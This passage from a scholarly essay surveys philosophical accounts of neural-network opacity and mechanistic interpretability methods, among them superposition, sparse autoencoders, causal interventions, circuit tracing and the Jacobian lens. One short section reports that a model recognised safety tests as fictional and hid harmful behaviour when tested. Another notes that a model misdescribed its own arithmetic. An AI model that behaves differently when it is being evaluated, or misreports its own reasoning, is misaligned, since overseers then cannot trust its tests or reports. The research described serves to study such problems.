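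Answering how-questions requires knowing intermediate states, but rarely the values of single weights. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that had learned to work out sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish each bracket before using its result, or work from left to right and switch plus and minus signs where the brackets require it. Both strategies give −1, but after reading the 3, a network using the first should hold an intermediate result of −1, and a network using the second should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to estimate the intermediate result from the first network's activations, and its estimates fitted the left-to-right strategy better. Zednik notes that this technique gives an engineer no obvious way to change what the network does and works only if researchers already have candidate strategies in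 mind.

Where-questions matter less often, because most systems run on standard hardware. But after a fatal self-driving car accident, investigators may need to know which component held the last data. A loan applicant may care which country's servers store her records, because that determines which laws apply.

### Meaning above the level of computation

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, agrees that relevance depends on the agent and adds a reason why a system's most basic elements are rarely the relevant ones. Scientists use a model to learn about something else, such as a climate or a brain, so they need to know which elements of the model correspond to elements of that phenomenon. A single brushstroke in a painting can stand for an object, but Greif compares computational elements to the letters of an alphabet, which have no such meaning on their own. Words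 and sentences do, and a reader can work out what a letter contributes only from them. Greif concludes that people have to look at the higher level of a computer model's interpreted output to establish what the model represents.

His argument rests on two facts about computation. Different sets of basic operations can carry out the same higher-level task, as Networks A and B do, and the same operations can serve different tasks. For example, Network A could control a staircase lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. With the same weights, it could also report whether two referees disagree about a paper, so studying the weights would never reveal whether the network was about lamps or referees.

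Greif allows an exception for phenomena that are themselves computational. The theory of predictive processing, for example, holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Researchers who model the brain this way intend parts of their network's design to correspond to parts of the brain's processing.

The argument shows that weights alone do not determine what a network represents, but internal elements can still have meaning once people have settled what the inputs and outputs stand for. For example, if the inputs of Network A are two switches, its second hidden unit stands for "both switches are up". A language model takes in and produces words, which already mean something to its users, so the alphabet comparison may make the search for meaning inside such a model look less promising than it is.

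### Input, procedure and output

Another proposal divides the relevant elements in the same way for everyone. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) start from a textbook description of an algorithm as a procedure that takes an input and produces an output. They call an algorithm opaque to an agent at a given time if she lacks a justification for its input, its procedure *or* its output.

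They explain the three possibilities with a neural network for recognising faces. Its input is opaque to a user who does not know which images the developers trained it on. Its procedure is opaque to a user who does not know what happens in the hidden layers. Its output is opaque to a user who knows that two photographs show the same person, but the network classifies them as different people.

In logical notation, with i for the input, p for the procedure and o for the output, the definition is:

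opaque = ¬K(i) ∨ ¬□(p) ∨ ¬B(o)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". K(i) holds if the input data are present in every situation the agent considers possible. □(p) holds if at least one piece of her evidence supports the procedure, even if other evidence counts against it. B(o) holds if she believes the output after combining as much of her evidence as she can without contradiction.

Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023) found this version too idealised and revised it for trained classifiers in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*. The input is now only the new material to be labelled, and the training set is part of the procedure. Their example is a classifier that identifies photographs of dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user gives it a picture of a cat whose head, but not its nose or whiskers, fits the pattern for dogs. She lacks a justification for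 the input if, for instance, she does not know that head shape matters. She lacks one for the procedure if she has evidence of how the classifier handles this cat but not of how it would handle a wolf. She lacks one for the output if the classifier calls the cat a dog and she does not believe it.

The condition on the output is hard to accept. An engineer who knows exactly why the classifier mistook the cat for a dog still disbelieves the result, so the classifier counts as opaque to her. In the revised version, a user needs only *not to disbelieve* the output, so someone with no opinion about the animal meets the condition. Disbelieving a result may be a good reason to investigate a system, but it is not the same as lacking access to one of its elements.

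The three-part definition also conflicts with Zednik's view. Under the definition, the algorithm is opaque to a teller who knows nothing of the loan system's procedure, whereas for Zednik she may have all the knowledge her job requires. The definition usefully draws attention to a computation's input and output data as well as its steps.

### One answer from a language model

Suppose that a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can repay her loan early without a fee, and the chatbot answers that she can. In fact her contract includes a fee. Before the language model received her question, the bank's software had added some instructions and an extract from the loan terms to the prompt. Several things could have gone wrong:

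| Cause of the wrong answer | Transparency that would reveal it | Person who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The extract came from last year's terms, which had no fee | Run | The employee who maintains the bank's documents |
| A programming error cut off the extract before the clause on fees | Structural, for the bank's software | The bank's programmer |
| The network had a small chance of producing a wrong word, and the random draw picked it | Run | Whoever sets the temperature |
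| The network has learned to treat loans of this type as free of fees, whatever the extract says | Functional, for the learned algorithm | The model's developer |

A sensible place to start is a complete record of the run, including the full prompt, the model version, its settings and the random draws. If the record shows last year's terms, an engineer can replace them with the current ones and rerun the model with everything else unchanged. If the answer is now correct, the old extract made the difference, and the bank has a usable explanation without anyone having examined the network's activations. If the prompt already contained the current clause and a rerun without randomness still gives the wrong answer, neither the bank's records nor the program that runs the network will be enough to explain the error. Someone has to find out how the network gets from the clause to its reply.

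Which of these findings a person needs depends on her role in Zednik's scheme. The customer is both operator and executor, since she types the question and decides whether to repay. Her why-question is whether "no fee" reflects her contract, and she has to look at the contract to answer it. A regulator wants to know whether the chatbot regularly misstates fees, so one run is of little use to her. The developer asks how the network used the extract. An engineer at the data centre would ask a where-question if one machine kept giving different answers from the others under identical settings. On the three-part definition, the output is not opaque to the customer as long as she believes it, although it is false and may cost her money.

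Explaining this one answer leaves most of the system unexplained, as Creel's argument about single paths would suggest. Someone could discover an outdated extract and still not know how the model would answer a question about mortgages when given the right documents.

### Can anyone be wrong about which elements matter?

If relevance depends on who is asking, people might seem to have the relevant elements whenever an explanation satisfies them. Creel reports that doctors often distrust diagnostic systems that give no reasons. A list of three symptoms might reassure them even though the system weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors in some other way. The worry is stronger if, as Greif says, people's interests in a model differ and often no universal standard determines what counts as relevant.

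The pluralists can reply that a task has a standard of success that does not depend on how satisfied anyone feels. A teller who believes the date format does not matter will get a meaningless score, whatever she thinks of it. An officer who trusts the tank classifier because she believes it responds to the shape of the tanks is mistaken about the element that matters most to her decision. Greif's remark is compatible with this, because each task can have its own standard even if no single standard applies to all tasks.

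Google's researchers treated the arms in the dumbbell pictures as a mistake in what the network had learned. Creel considers this a normative decision, since people make dumbbells for lifting, and a lifting arm could reasonably belong to the concept. The disagreement is easier to settle once we know what the classifier is for. A network that relies on arms will miss dumbbells on a shelf, which is a problem for a shop sorting photographs of its stock but may not matter to a gym looking for pictures of people exercising.

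This reply works best where someone has already defined the task well, as with the teller, and is weaker for the loan applicant. Zednik assigns her why-questions partly because European data protection law may entitle her to know which factors counted against her, while the data structures and processes belong to the company. He acknowledges that the extent of this right is disputed. But she may need more than the law lets her demand. If a programming error caused the refusal, she has as much reason as the engineer to want to know how the system reached its decision.

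For some tasks, it is also unclear in advance which elements matter. A regulator who wants to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the risk score knows what to look for, but she doesn't if she wants to know whether a language model might behave dangerously in a way that nobody has thought of. She still has a standard of success, since she fails if she misses the danger, but she may discover which element was relevant only after the harm has occurred. Scientists who simply want to understand a system are in a similar position, except that they don't even have a clear failure to show that they missed something.

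People can choose among true descriptions of a system according to their task, but the task does not affect whether a description is true. A description of how Network A works is false of Network B, however useful someone might find it. Pluralists can accept this, because Zednik's claim that many kinds of elements are equally real concerns descriptions of different kinds, such as a physical and a mathematical one, which need not conflict. Two accounts of the algorithm that one network has learned might well conflict, and knowing what an engineer wants to achieve would not show which is correct.

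## The mechanist view: learned features and the circuits that connect them

Mechanists try to find out by experiment which algorithm a network has learned. They explain a learned model's behaviour by its representations and the causal relations between them, rather than by individual weights or arithmetic steps. A representation is an internal pattern that stands for something and that the rest of the network uses accordingly. In Network A, for instance, they would explain the behaviour by h2, read as "both on", rather than by the weight of −2 by itself.

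Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this field seeks what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation, an account of how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon. They also distinguish a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*. In Network A, the vehicle is the value of h2 and the content is that both inputs are on. Researchers use "feature" for either, which causes confusion. Here it means the vehicle, a pattern in the activations, which people usually name after its content.

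The case for the view is strongest where many outputs have a common cause. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines two networks that name the city where a tourist attraction is. One has memorised a separate answer to every possible question. In the other, a single internal component is involved in every answer about the Eiffel Tower, however the user words the question. The two networks might give the same outputs, but changing that component in the second network would change all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, while a similar change in the first would affect only one answer. Budding takes this idea of a causal common factor from the philosopher Martin Davies, who doubted that neural networks could have any. She thinks there is preliminary evidence that some language models have them.

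Checking every step, as Humphreys's standard requires, means starting again with each question about the Eiffel Tower. Someone who knows the common factor already knows something about all of these questions.

### Representations that people cannot read

Humphreys's later work describes an obstacle to this programme. Rafael Alvarado and Paul Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, discuss representations that "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" and ask whether some of them are permanently unknowable. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs Humphreys's position from this essay and later ones. On this reconstruction, representational opacity arises because a deep network's representations are implicit and distributed. They are implicit because a person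 can find out what they refer to only through a further inference, which often nobody knows how to make. They are distributed because many units together represent one thing, and each unit helps represent many things. In most scientific models, by contrast, one variable stands for one quantity.

Like Beisbart's Susan, a person could check every step of a run without understanding it, because she would not know what its activation patterns referred to.

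Ratti replies that it matters only for some purposes. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot use a large learned model to explain how the parts of a cell interact, but they can still use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. This is a fair reply for scientists who want a classification, but it does not help the mechanists, who want an explanation.

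Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, sees no good reason to believe that a network's units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of its target, the system it models. He distinguishes this *relational* sense of "representation", common in the philosophy of science, from the *functional* sense common in neuroscience. In the functional sense, a pattern of activity represents something if it has an identifiable effect on behaviour or helps the system towards a goal. Duede grants that networks have functional representations. He also grants that a network as a whole represents its target, since people interpret its inputs and outputs as states of that target.

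One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy needed to form a compound from its elements. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their position in the periodic table and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes that the layers have such contents at all, which the developers should have established.

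He also argues that a single unit can hardly have a fixed meaning when representation is distributed. If every unit takes part in representing everything, retraining the network with one more example changes what each unit contributes to every content. Mechanists mostly agree with him about single units and look for meaning in patterns across many of them.

### Why single units mislead

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's units typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers attribute this partly to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit.

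A layer of two units can keep track of three topics in this way. Suppose that training has produced the following activations for texts on a single topic:

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three topics are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A later layer can test for a topic by multiplying each unit's activation by the topic's number for that unit in the table, adding the two products and replacing a negative result with zero. For a text about cooking, the test gives 1 for cooking and 0 for football and tax, so two units have represented three topics without error.

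The arrangement breaks down when a text covers more than one topic. A text about cooking and football has activations of 0.5 and 0.87, the sums of the two rows, and the tests find each topic at only half strength. If all three topics occur together, both activations are zero and the tests find nothing. Superposition therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together, as is the case for most concepts in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to represent more features than they have units when each feature is rare enough.

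Unit 1 responds to all three topics, so someone who studied only that unit could not tell whether an activation of 0.5 meant cooking with football, cooking with tax, or a faint trace of cooking alone. The topics correspond to directions in the space of both activations, and neither unit's axis lines up with all of them. A real layer has thousands of units, and a space with that many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another and so interfere very little.

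### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

In the example, the directions are known in advance. In a real model, researchers have to discover them, and a common tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller piece of machinery that they train on the activations of the network they are studying. It takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list of feature values f, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

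f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, bₑ and b_d are biases, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, and it penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. They usually also fix the length of each column of W_d at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

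The text about cooking shows why the penalty is necessary. An autoencoder with the three topic directions can rebuild the text's activations, 1 and 0, from feature values of 1 for cooking and 0 for the other topics. It can also rebuild them from 2 for cooking, 1 for football and 1 for tax, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set of values and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first.

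The penalty also distorts the result. Lowering the value for cooking from 1 to 0.95 minimizes the loss, because it reduces the penalty by 0.005 and raises the squared error by only 0.0025. This version of the method therefore has some built-in reconstruction error, which researchers have tried to reduce with other penalties. The error is larger in a real model, because the autoencoder has too few features for everything the network represents, and nobody knows what the missing part represents. Researchers also get coarser or finer features when they choose a different number of them, so it is unclear whether a network has one correct set.

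To name a feature, researchers read the texts on which its value is highest and look for what these have in common. A good name describes when the feature is active, but does not show that the network uses the feature.

### Testing whether the network uses a representation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against confusing information that is present in a network with information that it uses. They cite research on human vision, in which scientists can detect an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it. The warning also applies to the study of nested brackets that Zednik describes, which showed that the activations contained information about the intermediate result. The network might have reached its answer without using that information.

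A stronger test intervenes on the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it under the name of *causal abstraction*. A researcher first proposes a simple algorithm and pairs each of its variables with some part of the network. She then performs an *interchange intervention*:

1. She runs the network on a base input.
2. She runs it on a source input and records the value of the part she is testing.
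3. She runs it on the base input again, but inserts the recorded value and lets the rest of the calculation continue from there.
4. She makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every matched variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Take the earlier reading of Network A as the hypothesis, with h1 as the count and h2 as "both on", and call it the count algorithm. A rival hypothesis says that h1 stands for "at least one is on", and that the output is 1 if at least one input is on but not both. The two algorithms give the same answers to all four inputs, and both read h2 as "both on". Replacing only h2 gives these results:

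| Base | Source | h1 (base) | h2 (source) | Network A's output | Count algorithm | Rival algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, both inputs are on, but the researcher has replaced h2 with its value from a case where they are not both on. The network therefore doesn't correct the count and outputs 2, as the count algorithm predicts. The algorithm passes this test for all 16 pairs of base and source, and also when the researcher replaces h1 instead.

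The rival agrees with the network for 10 of the 16 pairs, but in all 10, as in the last row, the base and the source have the same h2, so the swap changes nothing. It is wrong about all six swaps that make a difference. Reporting only the share of matches would make the rival look better than it is. The result also depends on how the researcher reads the output. If she counts anything above 0.5 as "on" and everything else as "off", the rival passes for all 16 pairs too.

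The same test fails for Network B on either reading of the output. With 1, 0 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, h2 is 0 in both runs, so copying it from the source into the base leaves the output at 1. If h2 stood for "both on", the output should have dropped to −1. The interventions therefore distinguish two networks that give the same output on every ordinary input.

Switching a component off is a cruder test. Setting h2 to zero would show that Network A needs h2 but not what h2 does, and Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role for this reason. They add that a system may react to the damage. After researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), later parts of a language model partly compensate, more for some inputs than for others. Interchange interventions avoid some of this because they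 insert a value that the network really produces, but that value may never occur alongside the network's other values in normal use. Network A, for example, never has an h1 of 2 and an h2 of 0 when it runs normally. A large network might respond to such a combination in a way that shows little about its usual behaviour.

### Two ways of adding on a clock

In 2023, researchers used interventions and mathematical analysis to work out almost everything that certain small networks had learned. The task was modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero once they reach a fixed limit p. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 plus 5 is 2.

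Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add with a limit of 113. They found that it placed each number a on a circle, at the point (cos θa, sin θa), where θ is a fixed angle. It then combined the two points by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

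A matching rule gives the sine. Finally, the network gave each possible answer c a score of cos θ(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. With only one angle, neighbouring answers score almost the same, so the network added the scores from a handful of angles. The network failed when the researchers removed the parts of the calculation for these angles, while removing the other parts did no harm.

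Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found networks that performed the same task differently. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but took the point midway between them:

midpoint = cos(θ(a − b)/2) · (cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum, so doubling this angle gives the answer. On a clock face, the point between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and twice 3 is 6. Unlike the trigonometric rule, this method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. The factor cos(θ(a − b)/2) reflects this by shrinking to zero for opposite points. A network that uses this method therefore gives less certain answers for some pairs than for others, and relies on its other angles to compensate.

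Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could determine which method it learned from the same training data. Some networks ran both methods in parallel, and others learned something more complicated. Ordinary training can therefore produce networks like A and B, which reach the same answers using different algorithms.

These networks are still the mechanists' best case for a nearly complete explanation. But the researchers could recognise the cosines only because mathematicians already had a theory of addition on a circle, and no such theory exists for ordinary text.

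### Circuits in a language model

For a commercial model, researchers can give only partial explanations of single answers. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They first built a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace the original units. They produced these features with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of a layer of units rather than its own input. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, demonstrates the method on an 18-layer model.

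For each prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, and its lines show how strongly one feature promotes or suppresses another. The graph is too large to read, so they remove the parts that contribute little and manually group features with similar meanings. The result is a circuit, a set of connected features that carries out part of the computation.

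In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model output "Austin", and the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut also ran alongside these two steps. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, with the Dallas prompt as the base and the Oakland prompt as the source. When the researchers inserted features for places other than American states, they sometimes had to make those features much stronger to change the answer.

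The model used a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer. It led from a feature for adding something near 57, through one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, to a feature for sums near 92. Another path dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that acts as the addition-table entry for 6 and 9 and gives a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned this description from texts by people, and the description did not match its own circuit, so a model's explanation of itself cannot be taken as access to its internal elements.

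The table entry for 6 and 9 turned out to be a common factor of the kind Budding describes. It was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and the model had to predict when it would end. Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

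The method can also reveal intermediate conclusions that never appear in the text. The researchers described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a disease of the gall bladder or bile ducts. An intermediate diagnosis inside the model therefore affected its answer, whereas LIME fits its list of symptoms using only a model's inputs and outputs.

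Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That share is their own judgement, not a test score, and the cases they publish come from that quarter. They write that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph has *error nodes* for the difference between the replacement model and the original, and nobody can interpret them. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model takes information from at each point. A graph can therefore show what the model did with the word "Dallas", but not why it took information from that word.

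The tests also have a technical weakness. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the earlier layers at fixed values, so the setup guarantees that some of the effects inside those layers agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence, so the outputs "Sacramento" and "1998" count for more than any match between internal activations.

### Networks trained to be readable

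A replacement model always differs somewhat from the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by training the original model to be easier to interpret. They forced almost all of its weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, most of them about computer code, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they replaced the activations of everything else with their averages.

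One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects a quotation mark and another indicates which kind it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the place where the text should end. A reader can follow this circuit weight by weight, much as with Network A. For the same quality of prediction, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

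This is the closest anyone has come to combining the mechanists' explanation with the complete check that Humphreys wanted, though only for very simple tasks. It also weakens the objection that mechanists merely project concepts onto the activations, because the parts here are the model's own units, not the output of a second network. However, sparser models are less capable, though easier to read, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have many billions. Explaining a sparse model also does not explain the ordinary model that people use, although the paper includes preliminary attempts to connect the two.

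### Representations that a model can put into words

A more recent method gives up on complete circuits and asks which concepts a model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the *Jacobian lens*. At each position in the text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The last version of this list determines the logits. The lens estimates how a small change to the list at an earlier layer ℓ would affect the last version, both at the same position and at later ones:

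J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Applying J_ℓ to a particular list and converting the result into probabilities as usual ranks words by how strongly this internal state would generally dispose the model to say them. Averaging is essential because the effect in a single text would mix this general disposition with how the model was using the concept in that text.

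When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But its intermediate layers yielded words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed all the representations that the lens can pick out, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses these representations and does not merely contain them. In some safety tests, the words included "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test, and removing those representations sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour.

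The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. More importantly, it finds representations by their connection to words, so it could not detect one that had no such connection. This limits what it can show about the worry Alvarado and Humphreys raised in 2017, that some representations match no familiar concept. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the set they studied. Many of these may have ordinary meanings, such as a word's part of speech, but the lens cannot show how many do not.

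### What features show about the world

These results weaken Duede's argument from distribution. If every unit took an equal part in representing everything, researchers should not be able to replace the model's representation of Texas with that of California and get "Sacramento" as the answer. Some patterns across units have stable effects in very different contexts, even though single units may well lack fixed meanings.

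Most of this evidence concerns representation in the functional sense, which Duede never disputed. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that interventions on a network explain the network, not the part of the world it is about. A network may use a feature to make accurate predictions without giving scientists a sound basis for conclusions about that part of the world.

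The Dallas example seems to partly fit the relational sense. The model's internal steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin match relations between real places, and the match still holds when researchers swap one state for another. But the researchers could recognise the match only because they already knew the geography. Where the facts are unknown, an equally clear circuit might reflect a quirk of the training data. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which need evidence from outside the model. Kieval thinks scientists can have some justification in advance if they build established knowledge of their subject into the network's design, though that justification remains open to revision.

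In Duede's chemical example, then, chemists who find a feature that matches a column of the periodic table learn something about the network but nothing new about the elements. A feature that matched no known property would be more interesting, but chemists would have to make and measure new compounds to find out whether it reflected a property of matter or only of the data.

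## The view that training belongs among the relevant elements

Whether a feature reflects the world or a quirk of the data depends on how the network came to have it. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku arose from its training data, its initial weights and the procedure that adjusted those weights; nobody put them there. One can therefore count training among the relevant elements of a learned model, because explaining why the model has a feature requires knowing how the feature arose.

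Networks A and B are a simple example that supports this view. Training adjusts weights only while there is an error to reduce, and both networks already give the right output for all four inputs. A training run that starts with either network's weights therefore leaves them unchanged. The data and the learning procedure are the same in both runs, so only the starting weights can explain why one network has a unit for "both on" and the other doesn't.

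### Learning opacity

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of ignorance about neural networks. *Prediction opacity* is ignorance of the real-world patterns a trained network encodes. *Learning opacity* is not understanding how the weights changed during training or the phenomena that resulted. One of these phenomena is *grokking*, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after memorising its training examples.

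Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, hold that training is transparent and only the trained model is opaque. After all, students in a first course on machine learning often write their own training programs. The two positions are compatible, because someone can know a rule without knowing what happens when a computer applies it many times. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology:

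xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Anyone can apply this rule with a pocket calculator, but after ten steps a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.530 and one of 0.52 leads to 0.996.

Stein and Raidl treat training as a similar system, whose state is the list of weights and whose environment is the training data. They trace learning opacity to three properties that complexity scientists find in natural systems: sensitivity to the starting state, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

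Developers draw the starting weights at random from a probability distribution. In experiments that Stein and Raidl cite, changing only the parameters of this distribution altered the error on new examples by up to 12%, and in one case determined whether training settled on a solution at all. This is sensitivity to the choice of distribution, which is looser than the population formula's sensitivity to exact starting values.

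Feedback arises because every weight affects how the others change. In a network like A or B, let v₂ be the weight from h2 to the output y, and w the weight from an input x to h2. If t is the right answer and training reduces the squared error, each step changes w as follows whenever h2 is active:

new w = w − 2ε(y − t) · v₂ · x

Here ε sets the size of the step. The output y depends on all the weights, and v₂ is changing too. For realistic networks, researchers have no manageable formula for where such a process leads, so they run it repeatedly and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl point out that this approach has the usual weaknesses of statistical inference, such as experiments that favour the result a researcher hopes for.

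Training is also sensitive to the content and order of the data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the retrained network changed its classification of 16 out of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to do this, so the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary image matters. But it shows that looking at training data is not enough to judge their effect.

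Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning itself, not from a lack of access or from people's cognitive limitations, and that some of it may be irreducible. They go too far in ruling out cognitive limitations. On their own account, sensitivity to starting weights and data matters because experts cannot foresee the effects of their choices without running the training. That inability depends partly on the experts, since a more experienced or more intelligent agent might foresee more.

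### How a network learned and what it learned

Stein and Raidl's distinction resembles two earlier ones, by the philosophers Anders Søgaard and Florian Boge. Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say in general why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data.

To find the source of each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes an easily understood model, such as a small decision tree (a series of if-then questions), and adds one typical property of neural networks. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity. Size is enough to cause inference-opacity, since nobody can take in a tree with a million branches, but not training-opacity, since some statistical models have millions of parameters that are each just a frequency anyone could count in the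 data. Søgaard attributes training-opacity to *incrementality*. A network learns from small batches of examples in sequence, so the result depends on their order.

He thinks even a network with two weights would be training-opaque, but this depends on how long it trained. If it went through only three updates and someone recorded the examples, a person could redo the whole training on paper. Training seems to be hard to follow when the series of updates is long or unrecorded, so size matters here too, though it is the size of the training history.

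Boge distinguishes *how* a network learns from *what* it has learned. The first dimension is close to training-opacity. The second concerns the patterns in the data that make the network successful, which its users may know nothing about. In one of his examples, physicists removed information about a hypothetical particle's mass from their data, and a network could no longer tell traces of the particle from background events. They found out what the network relied on without studying how its weights had changed. Boge also describes research on how information moves through a network's layers during training, which did not depend on what the data were about. He concludes that the two dimensions are independent, because researchers can address each without the other.

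Not knowing what a network has learned, in Boge's sense, differs somewhat from Søgaard's inference-opacity. Someone could follow every step from input to output in a small tank classifier without realising that one of its inputs tracks the weather. Boge also considers this kind of opacity unique to deep networks, whereas Søgaard finds inference-opacity in any sufficiently large model. More importantly for the case for training, Boge thinks scientists can learn about the world from a network without understanding its training in full detail. If so, training matters much more for explaining the network than for explaining what scientists use the network to study.

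### Tracing an output to its training examples

Developers often have a narrower question about training, namely which examples led to a particular output. They could remove an example, train the model again and compare the results, but this would take a full training run for every example. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

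change in f(q) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the example to remove and n is the number of training examples. The output to explain is f(q), for instance the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its reply to a prompt q. The other terms work as follows:

- ∇L(z) lists how fast the error on z would change with each weight. It is large if the example was still pulling on the weights when training ended.
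- H, the *Hessian*, describes how the average error curves as the weights change. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the other examples offer little resistance.
- ∇f(q) lists how fast the output would change with each weight, and so converts this movement into a change in the output.

If the result is strongly negative, the model would have been less likely to give this reply without z.

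Suppose a model has a single weight, which it outputs whatever the input. If it trains on 100 numbers and the error is half the squared difference between its output and each number, it learns their average, say 3. For a training example of 6, ∇L is 3 − 6 = −3, while H and ∇f are both 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 6 would change the output by −0.03. The true change, from 300/100 to 294/99, is −0.0303.

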